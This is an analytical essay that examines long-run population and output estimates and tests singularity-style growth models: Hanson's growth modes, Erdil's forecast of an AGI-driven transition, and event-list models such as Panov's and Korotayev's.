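The earliest population figures are very rough. The ecologist Edward Deevey estimated 1 million people in 300,000 BCE by assuming 0.012 people per square kilometre across 85 million square kilometres. A later calculation of the same kind, which Hanson prefers, gives half a million people for an even earlier period, but Roodman found that its inputs multiply to nearly 10 million. For later dates, Roodman cites error margins of ±100% in 10,000 BCE, ±75% in 1 CE, ±25% in 1700 and ±1% in 2000, from a database built for climate research.

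Published population totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because authors copy and adjust one another's figures. DeLong took his from the economist Michael Kremer, who relied on McEvedy and Jones for 10,000 BCE onward. McEvedy and Jones joked that they did "not often" pull their numbers out of the sky. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) finds that Maddison also draws heavily on their figures for the period before 1500.

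In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane calls most of the country figures before 1500 little more than guesses. He adds that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population from their view of the local economy, which makes such figures a poor guide to economic growth. Errors for individual countries partly cancel in a world total, but a shared mistake about how many people early farming could feed would not.

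The income figures before 1820 are weaker still. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy*, says the fullest evidence for those centuries concerns population, and estimates income from clues such as the share of people living in towns. DeLong instead estimated income from population growth. In the data from 1820 to the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with $1,165 more income per person, and he applied that relationship to earlier population growth.

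Roodman rejects this method because it applies a pattern from a period when incomes were escaping subsistence to one when they were not. Its estimates also matched Maddison's later figures poorly. Maddison has world income falling slightly between 1 and 1000 CE and then rising by a quarter by 1500, whereas DeLong has most of the rise in the first thousand years and little afterwards.

Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income rises and falls with population, so income in his series drops slightly after the Black Death, although in Europe it probably rose.

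Researchers are still revising the modern end of the record. According to GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), the latest update of Maddison's database adds preindustrial incomes for 13 countries and still shows the world economy beginning to accelerate only after 1820. The accompanying paper, Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (2025), examines how the choice of base year for comparing prices biases estimates of early incomes.

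### Tenfold steps in output and population

The first table below divides Roodman's GWP series into tenfold steps, starting from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. The dates assume steady growth between neighbouring data points. The length given for the unfinished era is the time a tenfold increase would take at the era's average growth rate up to 2019.

| Era | GWP at the end (1990 dollars) | Approximate dates | Era length (years) | Step rate (per year) | Speed-up factor |
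|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16 billion | 10,000–1510 BCE | 8,490 | 0.00012 | |
| 2 | $160 billion | 1510 BCE–1092 CE | 2,600 | 0.00038 | 3.3 |
| 3 | $1.6 trillion | 1092–1887 | 795 | 0.0013 | 3.3 |
| 4 | $16 trillion | 1887–1973 | 86 | 0.012 | 9.2 |
| 5 (unfinished) | $160 trillion | from 1973 | 69 | 0.014 | 1.2 |

The same procedure for population starts from 4 million people.

| Era | Population at the end | Approximate dates | Era length (years) | Step rate (per year) | Speed-up factor |
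|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 million | 10,000–1360 BCE | 8,640 | 0.00012 | |
| 2 | 400 million | 1360 BCE–1460 CE | 2,820 | 0.00035 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 4 billion | 1460–1974 | 514 | 0.0019 | 5.5 |
| 4 (unfinished) | 40 billion | from 1974 | 161 | 0.0062 | 3.2 |

The two measures place the first step within about 150 years of each other, but the second nearly four centuries apart. By 1092 income per person was about 27% above its starting level, and because growth was so slow, this small difference moved the second GWP step forward from 1460 to 1092. Roodman interpolated the 1092 income figure from Maddison's figures for 1000 and 1500, so the gap between the two dates rests on an assumption.

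Population and gross world product (GWP) give different step counts after 1800. By the early 1970s, population had completed three tenfold steps and GWP had completed four, with the extra step coming from a tenfold rise in income per person.

The last row of the population table is misleading because it shows a speed-up of 3.2 in a period when population growth fell from 1.9% a year to 1.1%. Growth since 1974 looks fast only because the previous era's average combines a few rapid decades with several slow centuries. Roodman notes that forecasters expect population growth to slow or stop by 2100. If it does, the fourth population era may never end.

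### How the table changes with the data

The two speed-up factors in the GWP table change with the starting point, so their equality at 3.3 only looks like the regular pattern that a discrete-era model needs. The next table repeats the calculation for completed eras only. DeLong's three series all start in 10,000 BCE.

| Series | Dates of the tenfold steps | Speed-up factors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
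| Roodman, from 10,000 BCE | 1510 BCE, 1092, 1887, 1973 | 3.3, 3.3, 9.2 | 4.6 |
| Roodman, from 5000 BCE | 1150 BCE, 1417, 1898, 1980 | 1.5, 5.3, 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Roodman, from 1 million BCE | 249,000 BCE, 3230 BCE, 436 BCE, 1744, 1940, 2007 | 3.1, 88, 1.3, 11, 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Roodman, with output in 10,000 BCE halved | 2560 BCE, 36 CE, 1829, 1959 | 2.9, 1.4, 13.8 | 3.9 |
| DeLong, without new goods | 1770 BCE, 1045, 1880, 1970 | 2.9, 3.4, 9.3 | 4.5 |
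| DeLong, with new goods | 1780 BCE, 1041, 1852, 1947, 1997 | 2.9, 3.5, 8.5, 1.9 | 3.6 |
| DeLong, with new goods and constant income before 1500 | 1400 BCE, 1471, 1863, 1952 | 3.0, 7.3, 4.4 | 4.6 |

Moving the start from 10,000 BCE to 5000 BCE changes the speed-up factors from 3.3, 3.3 and 9.2 to 1.5, 5.3 and 5.8, even though the data stay the same. Halving the first figure, which is well within its margin of error, moves the second step back by a thousand years. Starting a million years ago gives a speed-up of 88 followed by one of 1.3. Roodman prefers to leave out the period before language developed, some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, because ideas probably spread very differently then. That is a reasonable argument for a later start, but it doesn't justify choosing 10,000 BCE in particular.

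The treatment of early income matters about as much. If income was constant before 1500, DeLong's second step moves from 1041 to 1471 and the third era shrinks from 811 years to 393. In his series without new goods, output passes the second mark twice, in 1045 and again in about 1325, after falling below it in the thirteenth century. DeLong infers income from population growth, so his estimate of income falls when population stalls. Counting from the second crossing shortens the third era from 834 years to about 555.

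DeLong's correction for new goods mostly affects the recent eras. He estimates that three quarters of world spending in the 1990s went to kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. If real output depends on the range of goods as well as their quantity, output per person has grown by an extra factor of four since 1800. That is 0.6 of a tenfold step, enough to complete a fifth era by 1997. DeLong admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. Roodman omits the correction, noting that goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, and that he cannot measure by how much.

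The average speed-up varies less than the individual factors. Leaving aside the million-year series, it ranges from 3.6 to 4.6, which corresponds to an exponent B of about 0.55 to 0.66. This stability is partly built in, because the average depends only on the lengths of the first and last completed eras. Roodman's statistical fit uses all the data and gives a similar answer. When he lowered or raised the whole series in line with its margins of error, which changed the early figures most, B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, or a speed-up of 3.1 to 4.1 per tenfold step. The record therefore supports an average of about four, but not a regular speed-up from one era to the next.

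## Hanson's model of three exponential growth modes

In Hanson's model, output grows at a constant rate for two or three tenfold steps, so the speed-up factor between them is one, and then the growth rate jumps more than a hundredfold. The model therefore does not need a regular speed-up from one step to the next. Historians had long described hunting, farming and industry as separate stages, and economists had modeled single transitions between them. Roodman credits Hanson as the first to study economic output, rather than population, over a million years or more.

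### Two million years of output

Hanson finished a first version of the paper in September 1998 and revised it several times in 2000. The May 2000 revision uses 54 estimates of world output, measured as the number of people it could support at subsistence. Most come from DeLong's (1998) preferred series, which includes a fourfold adjustment for new kinds of goods.

For the period before 10,000 BCE, Hanson replaced DeLong's figures with two newer ones: 10,000 people in about 2 million BCE and half a million in about 750,000 BCE. The genetic study behind the first figure found only that the evidence could not rule out exponential growth. Hanson's preferred estimate is that the population doubled every 224,000 years. A population growing at that rate passes close to both figures and reaches 4.7 million by 10,000 BCE, near the usual estimate of 4 million.

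The case for constant growth in the hunting era therefore rests on three data points, and the middle one is doubtful. Roodman finds that the inputs to the calculation behind it multiply to nearly 10 million people. If that higher figure were right, population would have more than halved by 10,000 BCE, and there would be no steady hunting mode to fit.

### A sum of exponentials

Hanson's simpler model adds several quantities, each growing at its own constant rate. For example, if one savings account holds $1,000 and earns 1% a year while another holds $1 and earns 5%, their total grows at about 1% at first. The small account overtakes the large one after about 178 years, and eventually the total grows at nearly 5%.

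Hanson fit the model by choosing the starting sizes and growth rates that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of output. Three terms gave a visibly poor fit, so he used four.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth in output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | | 420-fold |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 267 | 180-fold |
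| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15 | 9-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 | at least 79-fold |

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for his model, against 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in 2004. These percentages probably refer to the logarithm of output rather than output. For example, DeLong's output figures for the years 1000 and 1250 are about the same, while output in a farming mode with an 860-year doubling time would have grown by about 22% over that period.

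The comparison also favors the exponentials because four of them have eight adjustable parameters, while a simple hyperbola has two or three. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman names Hanson's paper among the works that do not systematically measure how well their models fit. A proper measure would weigh accuracy against the number of parameters.

The unnamed mode is the weak part of this fit. Hanson labels it with question marks and thinks the fit includes it only because summing exponentials makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

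### Sharp and smooth transitions

His preferred model replaces the sum with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. They normally use it to combine inputs such as labor and machines. Hanson uses it to combine an old growth mode, x, with a new one, y:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The parameter a controls how abruptly growth changes. When a is one, C is the sum of x and y. As a becomes very large, C approaches whichever of x and y is bigger, so growth switches instantly when the new mode overtakes the old one. Values of a between zero and one make the transition more gradual than a sum would.

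The growth rate of C shows why. It is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, in which the new mode has the weight y^a/(x^a + y^a). If y is a thousand times x, the new mode's weight is 99.9% when a is one but only 67% when a is 0.1. (Hanson writes that the two growth rates simply add together when a is zero. As a approaches zero in this formula, each weight approaches one half, so the result is their average.)

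Hanson fitted three modes and two values of a, which again makes eight adjustable numbers. The average error fell slightly, to 1.7%. The next table adds the conversion to tenfold steps.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Growth in output due to the mode | Tenfold steps | Years per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 480-fold | 2.7 | 744,000 |
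| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 190-fold | 2.3 | 3,020 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | at least 590-fold | at least 2.8 | 21 |

The value of *a* is 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. Hanson takes the first value as a sign that farming replaced hunting, since the two competed for land and labor. He takes the second as a sign that industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and better machines raised farm output. This interpretation is plausible, but economists rarely let *a* exceed one, so 2.4 is better understood as a description of the curve than as a measured property of farming.

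We can convert both values into years. The new mode's weight takes 4.39/(a × the difference in growth rates) years to rise from 10% to 90%, or about 2,400 years for farming and 430 for industry. The farming transition took more years but lasted less than three of farming's doubling times, while the industrial transition lasts 68 of industry's. If the modes were simply added together, the same industrial mode would have taken over in about 40 years.

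The industrial transition therefore runs from about 1800 to 2230, with 2020 as its midpoint. In 2000, according to the fit, the economy was doubling every 14 years and slowly approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years.

The 2020 date puzzled early readers. Finney (2000), in *Re*, a mailing-list reply to a draft that gave the date as 2019, asked whether the world's agriculture could really still produce more than its industry. Hanson answers in his paper that much of the non-farming economy must belong to the old mode. But x and y cannot be parts of the economy in any ordinary sense, because they do not add up to total output. When they are equal and a is 0.094, the formula makes total output about 1,600 times as large as either.

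### Why growth might come in modes

Many activities grow fast, but most slow down when they reach the limits of the economy around them. In Hanson's account, a new mode starts when a rare activity instead changes the whole economy, until everything grows at roughly the same pace as that activity. He suggests that each mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or technical level before it can start, which would explain why faster growth did not begin earlier.

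A new mode should then be visible as a small, fast-growing activity long before it affects total output. Hanson's candidate for the industrial mode is science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. The match with the economy's later doubling time of 15 years is suggestive, but Hanson calls the evidence weak. Other measures of science grew at different rates, with important discoveries doubling every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so a search for a matching rate was likely to find one.

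### The speed-up per tenfold step

In the abstract of the later 2000 version of his paper, Hanson says that each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew a hundred times faster than the one before. If "a few hundred" means 300, a mode lasts about 2.5 tenfold steps, and the average acceleration exponent B is log(100)/log(300), or 0.81. The detailed figures from May give a B of 0.89 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.94 for the change from farming to industry.

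An average B of 0.81 corresponds to a speed-up of 6.4 per tenfold step, but no step in Hanson's model has that speed-up. A farming society takes 3,020 years to grow tenfold and another 3,020 to do it again. With a steady speed-up of 6.4, the second step would take 470 years. The two models agree over a whole mode, but their forecasts from the middle of a mode are very different.

Averaging over Hanson's entire series gives a lower exponent. From 2 million BCE to 2000, the fitted curve rises by 7.7 tenfold steps while its doubling time falls from 224,000 years to 14, a 16,000-fold speed-up. That makes B about 0.55, the same as Roodman's estimate for a smooth curve. The average is lower because the period includes three growth modes but only two jumps, the second unfinished. A high average therefore depends on another jump happening fairly soon.

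### Projecting the next mode

Hanson's forecast assumes that two features of past modes will carry over to the next: how many times output doubles before a transition, and how many times the doubling time halves when the transition occurs. He treats the past values as random draws from a fixed distribution and uses each value in turn as a prediction.

To get a third value, Hanson adds an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains. Their size doubled about every 34 million years for 550 million years, or 16 times in all. He concedes that brain size is not obviously comparable with economic output.

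Dividing an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives new doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. The sum-of-exponentials model has four past speed-ups, including two small ones on either side of its unnamed mode, and gives a much wider range, from about 18 days to four years.

The date depends on which doublings count.

| What stays the same between modes | Compared with hunting and farming | Compared with brain growth |
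|---|---|---|
| Growth in total output due to the mode (CES) | 1976 and 1996 | 2072 |
| Growth of the mode's own term while it dominates (CES) | 2067 and 2075 | 2120 |
| Growth in output due to the mode (sum of exponentials) | 1963, 2032 and 2066 | 2162 |

The third row has an extra date because it also uses the unnamed mode. By the first method, both dates based on human history had passed before Hanson published them. The second method starts the count in 2020, the least convincing date in the fit, which makes both dates about 80 to 90 years later.

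Hanson also describes how the change would unfold if it began in 2041. The growth rate that year would be only 6% higher than before, so a rate of 5% would become 5.3%. By 2047, output would have grown by a larger factor than in the preceding two million years.

The forecast changed considerably between versions. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) forecast a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between a month and four years. The draft that Finney discussed in March 2000 still used the older prehistoric data, and its CES fit split hunting into two modes, with doubling times of 1,367,000 and 130,000 years. The April revision used new data, and those two modes became one. *Re* (Hanson 2000), the message announcing that revision, calls the result "a fantastic and radical prediction" and gives the next doubling time in weeks. The abstract of the later 2000 version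 gives it in days.

Hanson became less confident as he predicted faster growth. In the May revision, he concludes that the economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. In the later text, quoted in Cold Takes, he says only that it "could see" one, and the later abstract says the evidence "weakly suggests" a new mode.

*Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's restatement for a general audience in IEEE Spectrum, describes jumps of 60-fold and 250-fold. It says that a similar jump would shorten today's 15-year doubling time to between a week and a month. The arithmetic is wrong, because dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months. The published range fits a starting doubling time of about six years.

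The mistake seems to come from mixing two descriptions of industry. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an earlier essay by Hanson, puts current growth at about 60 times faster than farming and the completed industrial mode at 150 times faster. The IEEE article takes its jump from the description of current growth and its starting point from that of the completed mode.

### Erdil's forecast

The forecaster Ege Erdil uses Hanson's figures in the Metaculus essay *Phase transitions and AGI*. He asks how soon another jump in growth is likely and whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work, would cause it.

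Erdil argues that the modes are real phase changes rather than convenient divisions of a curve. He relies more on general history than on Hanson's series. Industrialization brought falling birth rates, large cities and less authoritarian government at roughly the same time, and the move to farming similarly changed many parts of life. He thinks a single smoothly rising growth rate does not explain why such changes happen together. The argument shows that societies reorganized, but they can do so while growth accelerates smoothly. Erdil became less certain after a dispute with the AI researcher Paul Christiano over smooth curves.

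His forecast ignores calendar time and counts doublings of output. He takes 8.9 doublings for hunting and 7.5 for farming, and assumes that industry has completed 10 so far. He then supposes that every mode has the same fixed chance of ending at each doubling, however long it has already lasted. The chance itself is unknown, so he starts with a standard prior that favors no particular value and updates it on the three numbers. His assumptions lead to a short formula:

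probability of at least n more doublings = (26.4/(26.4 + n))²

Here 26.4 is the total number of doublings observed, and the exponent, 2, is the number of completed modes. Two more doublings would take about 40 years at Erdil's 20 years each. The formula gives an 86% chance that the industrial mode will still be going then, which leaves his 14% probability that it will have ended.

Erdil's rough median is seven more doublings, or about 140 years. This assumes a constant 10% chance of change per doubling, a shortcut he says is rather optimistic about how soon the change will come. The full formula has a median of 11 doublings, or about 220 years, and its central 90% range runs from 0.7 to 92 doublings, or from 14 years to more than 1,800. So two completed modes barely constrain the length of the third, even assuming all three follow the same rule.

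The choice of rule matters even more. Erdil also tries a Pareto distribution, which makes very long modes much more likely. The same calculation then gives a median of about 175 further doublings, which would multiply output by about 10^53. Erdil reasonably prefers the first rule because such growth is probably physically impossible.

Erdil treats the historical forecast as a starting point to combine with other evidence. To raise the chance of a transition within two doublings to 50%, that evidence would have to be about six times as likely to appear if the transition were near as if it were not. Erdil judged that AI progress at the time was far weaker evidence than this. He still gave AI a 65% chance of being the cause if a transition came within about a century, because he could think of no other technology likely to produce one.

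A lack of warning signs does not reassure him, because he estimates that past transitions became visible less than half a doubling time in advance, which would now mean less than a decade. By 2025 he expected AGI much sooner than the essay's starting point would suggest. Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* reports that he and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at Mechanize, expected it in 2045 or later, followed by explosive economic growth.

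### Checking the fitted curves

Hanson tested his models by refitting them to data that stopped in 1900 and forecasting the next century. World output in his series grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The sum-of-exponentials model forecast 35-fold growth, and the CES model forecast 22-fold. The refitted CES model put the industrial transition in about 2060 instead of 2020, but its industrial doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than dates. He preferred the CES model despite its worse forecast.

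Later data fit Hanson's model less well. His fitted parameters imply that output should have grown 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but in Roodman's series it only doubled. Part of the gap may come from DeLong's adjustment for new kinds of goods, which Roodman leaves out. But the parameters also imply that growth should have risen to nearly 6% a year by now, and the world economy has shown no such acceleration.

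Erdil attributes the late date of 2020 to the gradual spread of industrialization, which began in Britain and the Netherlands, moved through Europe and its offshoots, and reached Japan and other countries later. Even if each country had changed abruptly, the world total would have changed gradually, and a curve fitted to that total would put the midpoint late.

This accounts for the slow transition but not for the 6.3-year doubling time, which means growth of nearly 12% a year. Erdil puts normal industrial growth at about 3% and attributes faster growth to countries catching up. At 3%, output doubles every 23 years, only about 40 times as fast as under farming. Another 40-fold jump would cut the doubling time to seven months, and a jump as large as the one to farming would cut it to about five weeks. If Erdil is right about industrial growth, Hanson's figure of two weeks or less comes from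 extending the fitted curve to a speed the world economy has never reached.

In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says his model predicts a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago. Many archaeologists had described a sudden revolution in human behavior about 50,000 years ago. To support his model, Hanson cites newer finds that suggest gradual change, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than any previously known and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites.

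These finds are evidence against a sudden revolution, but they are weak evidence of how quickly population or output grew. The prediction also conflicts with the 2000 fit, in which farming took over in about 2,400 years. Hanson gets a much longer transition by assuming that the change to farming was as gradual, relative to its speed, as the change to industry. If *a* were 0.094 for farming too, the transition would take about 60,000 years.

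### Hall's shrinking jumps

In the Foresight Institute essay that proposes jumps of 250, 60 and 15, J. Storrs Hall objects to both the size of Hanson's next jump and its mathematics. If every mode lasted about eight doublings and every jump were 144-fold, a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks would last 18 weeks, and the infinitely many modes after it would fit into the following day. Hall thinks feedback in a physical economy produces exponential growth, perhaps very fast, but not infinite output. This is wrong as a general rule, since feedback does lead to a singularity in any model where the growth rate rises strongly enough with size, but it is a much safer claim about real economies.

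Hanson asks only whether there will be one more jump, so his forecast does not depend on the infinite series. He thinks an endless succession of jumps is unreasonable. Even a mode that doubled output only every two years would end after 20 doublings, or 40 years, and he expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of that.

Hall supports the smaller jump by arguing that each mode starts with a new way of handling information, and physical effects follow. Printing and science came before industry, and the number of scientific papers doubled every 15 years, about as fast as the industrial economy later did. By the same pattern, computers and the internet, which improve with a doubling time of about a year, would precede an economy that doubles every year. Hall expects the shift to take about a decade, probably between the 2020s and the 2040s.

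The proposed forerunner of farming is writing, along with earlier marks such as tallies and cave pictures, though Hall calls the comparison a shot in the dark. Full writing came thousands of years after farming, and nobody has measured how quickly the earlier marks spread.

How much the jumps shrink also depends on which version of Hanson's industrial mode we use. Hall uses a 60-fold jump for industry, based on the current 15-year doubling time, which is about a quarter of the previous jump. With the CES figures, the jumps are 246-fold and 144-fold. If they kept shrinking in that proportion, the next would be about 84-fold and would cut a 6.3-year doubling time to 27 days, which is closer to Hanson's forecast than to Hall's.

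## Models that date eras by a list of major events

Hanson's curves depend on guesses about output in periods that left no economic records. Event-list models don't need those guesses because they use only the dates of major turning points. Any event with a date can be included, so some lists start with the origin of life or the formation of the Milky Way. But someone has to decide which events count as major.

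### Panov's rule

Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, gives the best-known rule of this kind. Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, lists 19 "biospheric revolutions". They begin with the origin of life 4 billion years ago, include the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools, farming and steam power, and end with the information revolution in 1950. The rule for their dates is:

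t(n) = t* − T/α^n

Here n is the event's number, counting from zero, t(n) is its date, and t* is the date at which the series converges, its finite-time singularity. T is the length of the whole span, about 4 billion years, and each phase is shorter than the last by a factor of α. Panov estimates α at 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* at 2004 ± 15 years.

The time left until t* shrinks by a factor of α from each event to the next, so the gaps between events shrink by the same factor and form a geometric series. With α = 2.67, the gaps shrink tenfold about every 2.3 events (ln(10)/ln(2.67)).

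Panov's events lie close to a straight line on a chart of the event number against the logarithm of the time left. The vertical axis covers nearly eight factors of ten, however, so a small distance from the line can represent a large error in years. When T and α are refitted to his dates with t* kept at 2004, the line puts the start of farming about 19,000 years ago, while his list puts it between 9,000 and 12,000 years ago.

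Panov also applies the rule to the phase before event zero, when chemical evolution led to life. The rule implies that this phase lasted about 6 billion years, longer than the Earth has existed. He therefore suggests that it took place on older planets and that life reached the Earth through space. A simpler conclusion is that the rule doesn't hold before event zero. Panov calls the rule a description rather than a theory, and considers it unfit for serious prediction of the far future or the distant past.

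### Schmidhuber's halving intervals

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber lists all the events in his model, where the interval between events halves each time and so shrinks tenfold every 3.3 events. The list runs from the spread of modern humans out of Africa, 512 lifetimes before 2040 (he counts a lifetime as 80 years), to the personal computer and the World Wide Web in about 2000.

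Some entries fit only loosely. The entry for about 1400 covers the Mongol Empire, European printing and the Reformation. The list's 10% margin of error is 64 years for that date, but Mongol armies reached central Europe in 1241 and the Reformation began in 1517, both more than a century from 1400.

Schmidhuber finds the same halving of intervals in the history of computing, with breakthroughs in 1623, the 1830s, the 1930s and 1990. This shorter list puts the next breakthrough in 2015, while the list for all of history, which also appears in *2006*, puts it in about 2020. He expects computers to match or exceed the raw computing power of a human brain by each date. That forecast extends a steady trend in hardware, so even if it came true, it would be little evidence that the intervals between major breakthroughs halve.

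### Korotayev's fit to two lists

Andrey Korotayev works in big history, which studies everything since the Big Bang as a single process. His paper *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) compares Panov's list with one from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil took that list of 27 milestones from the forecaster Theodore Modis, and Bellina and colleagues use it too.

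He first turns each gap into a rate. If the next event comes 100 years later, the rate is a hundredth of an event per year. He then fits this curve to the rates:

rate = C/(t* − t)^β

Here t is the date, C and β are constants, and the best t* minimizes the squared errors. The fit gives t* = 2029 and β = 1.003 for Modis's list, and t* = 2027 and β = 1.01 for Panov's. Both curves account for about 99.9% of the variation in the rates.

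When β is one, the pace of events rises tenfold each time the time left until t* falls tenfold. Korotayev's curve for Modis's list gives about one major event per thousand years around 29 CE and one per century around 1829. Korotayev shows that a hyperbola fits this list much better than an exponential curve, although Kurzweil had called the acceleration exponential.

For Panov's list, the constant C is 1.886, and a smooth curve with that value would produce about 35 events between the origin of life and 1991, but the version of the list that Korotayev uses has only 20. The excess arises because he assigns the average rate over each gap to the gap's opening date, when the curve is still low. In a later version of the paper, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, he mentions calculations by Alexey Fomin that use the middle of each gap instead and bring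 C closer to one.

The choice of method also affects t*. Panov got 2004 and Korotayev got 2027 from almost the same dates. This 23-year difference is a better guide to the uncertainty than the two-year difference between Korotayev's own results.

### A singularity or an inflection

Korotayev does not expect change to become enormously faster around 2027. His main reason is the population curve of von Foerster and colleagues, which has the same form and nearly the same t*. He says population departed from that curve around 1973, decades before t*, and thinks the pace of evolution and technology has started to slow in the same way. He therefore reads t* as a sign of an inflection point, where acceleration gives way to slower change.

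This is a sensible way to treat a singularity date, but the evidence for a slowdown comes from population and economic data, not from the event lists. In Modis's list, the last gap is 45 years, only slightly shorter than the 50-year gap before it. In Panov's, a 115-year gap is followed by one of 41 years, so the events were still speeding up. The studies that Korotayev cites for slowing technology date from 2020 or earlier, so they don't provide evidence about the years since.

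The hyperbola is also hard to check against recent events. Panov's Russian version of the list ends with the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. If α is 2.67 and t* is 2027, the next turning points should have come in about 2013, 2022, 2025 and 2026. Candidates for those years would be easy to find, because the method has no test of how important an event must be.

Modis had already read his own data as part of a logistic curve, or S-curve. Such a curve is almost exponential at first and levels off as it approaches a ceiling. Its proportional growth rate has fallen by 10% a tenth of the way to the ceiling and by half at the halfway point, which is the inflection point. Modis puts the inflection point at around 2000, so in his view complexity has been growing more slowly since then.

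Kurzweil also uses S-curves, but in his model, when one technology levels off, another with a steeper curve replaces it, so progress as a whole stays exponential. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, describes his long dispute with Modis. Kurzweil thinks he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves take to level off.

Past data are a poor way to tell whether growth is exponential or logistic, since a logistic curve resembles an exponential until it gets fairly close to its ceiling. Fisher and Severini give the example of a curve that Modis fitted in 2005, in which internet use levelled off at about 72%. In the United States it has since passed 90%. Internet use, as a percentage, at least has a known maximum, whereas nobody knows whether complexity has a maximum or what it would be.

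Like Kurzweil, the big-history researcher David LePoire nests smaller curves within a larger one, but he expects the larger curve to level off. He describes life, humanity and technological civilization as three major phases of this logistic learning curve. He places the present at its inflection point, where only half of the discoveries have been made, so he expects three more phases without further acceleration. His reasons include costlier energy, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the need to spend more on the environment. These could plausibly cause a slowdown, but the prediction of three more phases depends on assuming that the present is the midpoint.

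### What grows between events

Most event lists have no measure of capability that could define tenfold steps. The factor by which the gaps between their events shrink mainly reflects how finely the author divides the past. For example, Leonid Grinin's list of technological transitions has almost twice as many entries since the beginning of farming as Panov's. According to Korotayev, the gaps in Grinin's list shrink by a factor of only about 1.65.

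Of these models, only *A rigorous periodization of 'big' history* (Robert Aunger, 2007) attaches a measured quantity to each event. The next table compares the lists. The factor for Modis's list is an average that assumes Korotayev's t* of 2029.

| List | Shrink factor per event | Events for gaps to shrink tenfold | What stands for capability | Growth measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panov | 2.67 | 2.3 | Number of revolutions | No |
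| Modis and Kurzweil | 2.1 | 3.1 | Complexity, counted in milestones | No |
| Schmidhuber | 2 | 3.3 | Nothing explicit | No |
| LePoire | about 3 | 2.1 | Learning or discoveries | No |
| Grinin | 1.65 | 4.6 | Number of technological transitions | No |
| Aunger | Irregular | Irregular | Energy flow per gram | Yes |

Counting each event as one unit of complexity does not solve the problem. By that count, complexity in Modis's list first rose tenfold with the tenth milestone, the first orangutan, 16.5 million years ago, and will not rise tenfold again until the hundredth.

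Bellina and colleagues propose a mechanism for how milestones accumulate. In their model, any combination of existing milestones may produce a new one, and each new milestone multiplies the rate at which more appear by 1.67 for Modis's list or 1.84 for Panov's. The model reproduces the hyperbola. But one of Modis's milestones includes an asteroid collision, which can't result from combining earlier milestones such as flowering plants and mammals.

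They also object to treating the milestones and world population as the same process. Population follows a hyperbola, but for milestones only the yearly rate does, and their total number rises much more slowly. Korotayev accepts the distinction but argues that the two are connected, relying on Fomin's finding that population grew by a similar factor, about 2.5 to 2.8, from each of Panov's revolutions in human history to the next. If so, the human part of the list is a discrete-era model with population as the capability measure, and a tenfold step takes 2.2 to 2.5 events.

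This link is weaker than it looks. On von Foerster's curve, dividing the time left until t* by 2.67 multiplies population by 2.67. Population would therefore grow by a constant factor across any series of dates whose distance from 2027 shrinks by a constant factor, even if nothing happened on those dates. The 0.997 correlation Korotayev reports between population and the rate of events has the same origin.

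Aunger's measure is energy flow density, the free energy that passes through each gram of a structure per second. He looks for transitions that combine a new energy source, a new form of organization and a new means of control, such as the steam engine, the democratic nation-state and the railroad. He then uses breaks in the trend of energy flow to group these transitions into four eras: cosmological, biological, cultural and technological. The main energy sources of these eras are, in order, nuclear fusion, metabolism, tools and machines.

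Aunger's figures for energy flow contain three tenfold steps, although none of them is one of his eras. Energy flow was 1,000 ergs per second per gram in the first cells, 3.5 billion years ago. It reached 10,000 with multicellular life 700 million years ago, 100,000 with plow farming and mills 1,000 years ago, and 1 million with electricity 150 years ago, although Aunger interpolated the last value. The three steps took 2.8 billion years, 700 million years and 850 years.

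The speed-up factors are therefore 4 and about 800,000. On this measure, history did accelerate, but the factor was nowhere near constant. Energy per gram also does not count population growth, so a thousandfold increase in the number of farmers would not change it. The present-day figure is for an American rather than an average person.

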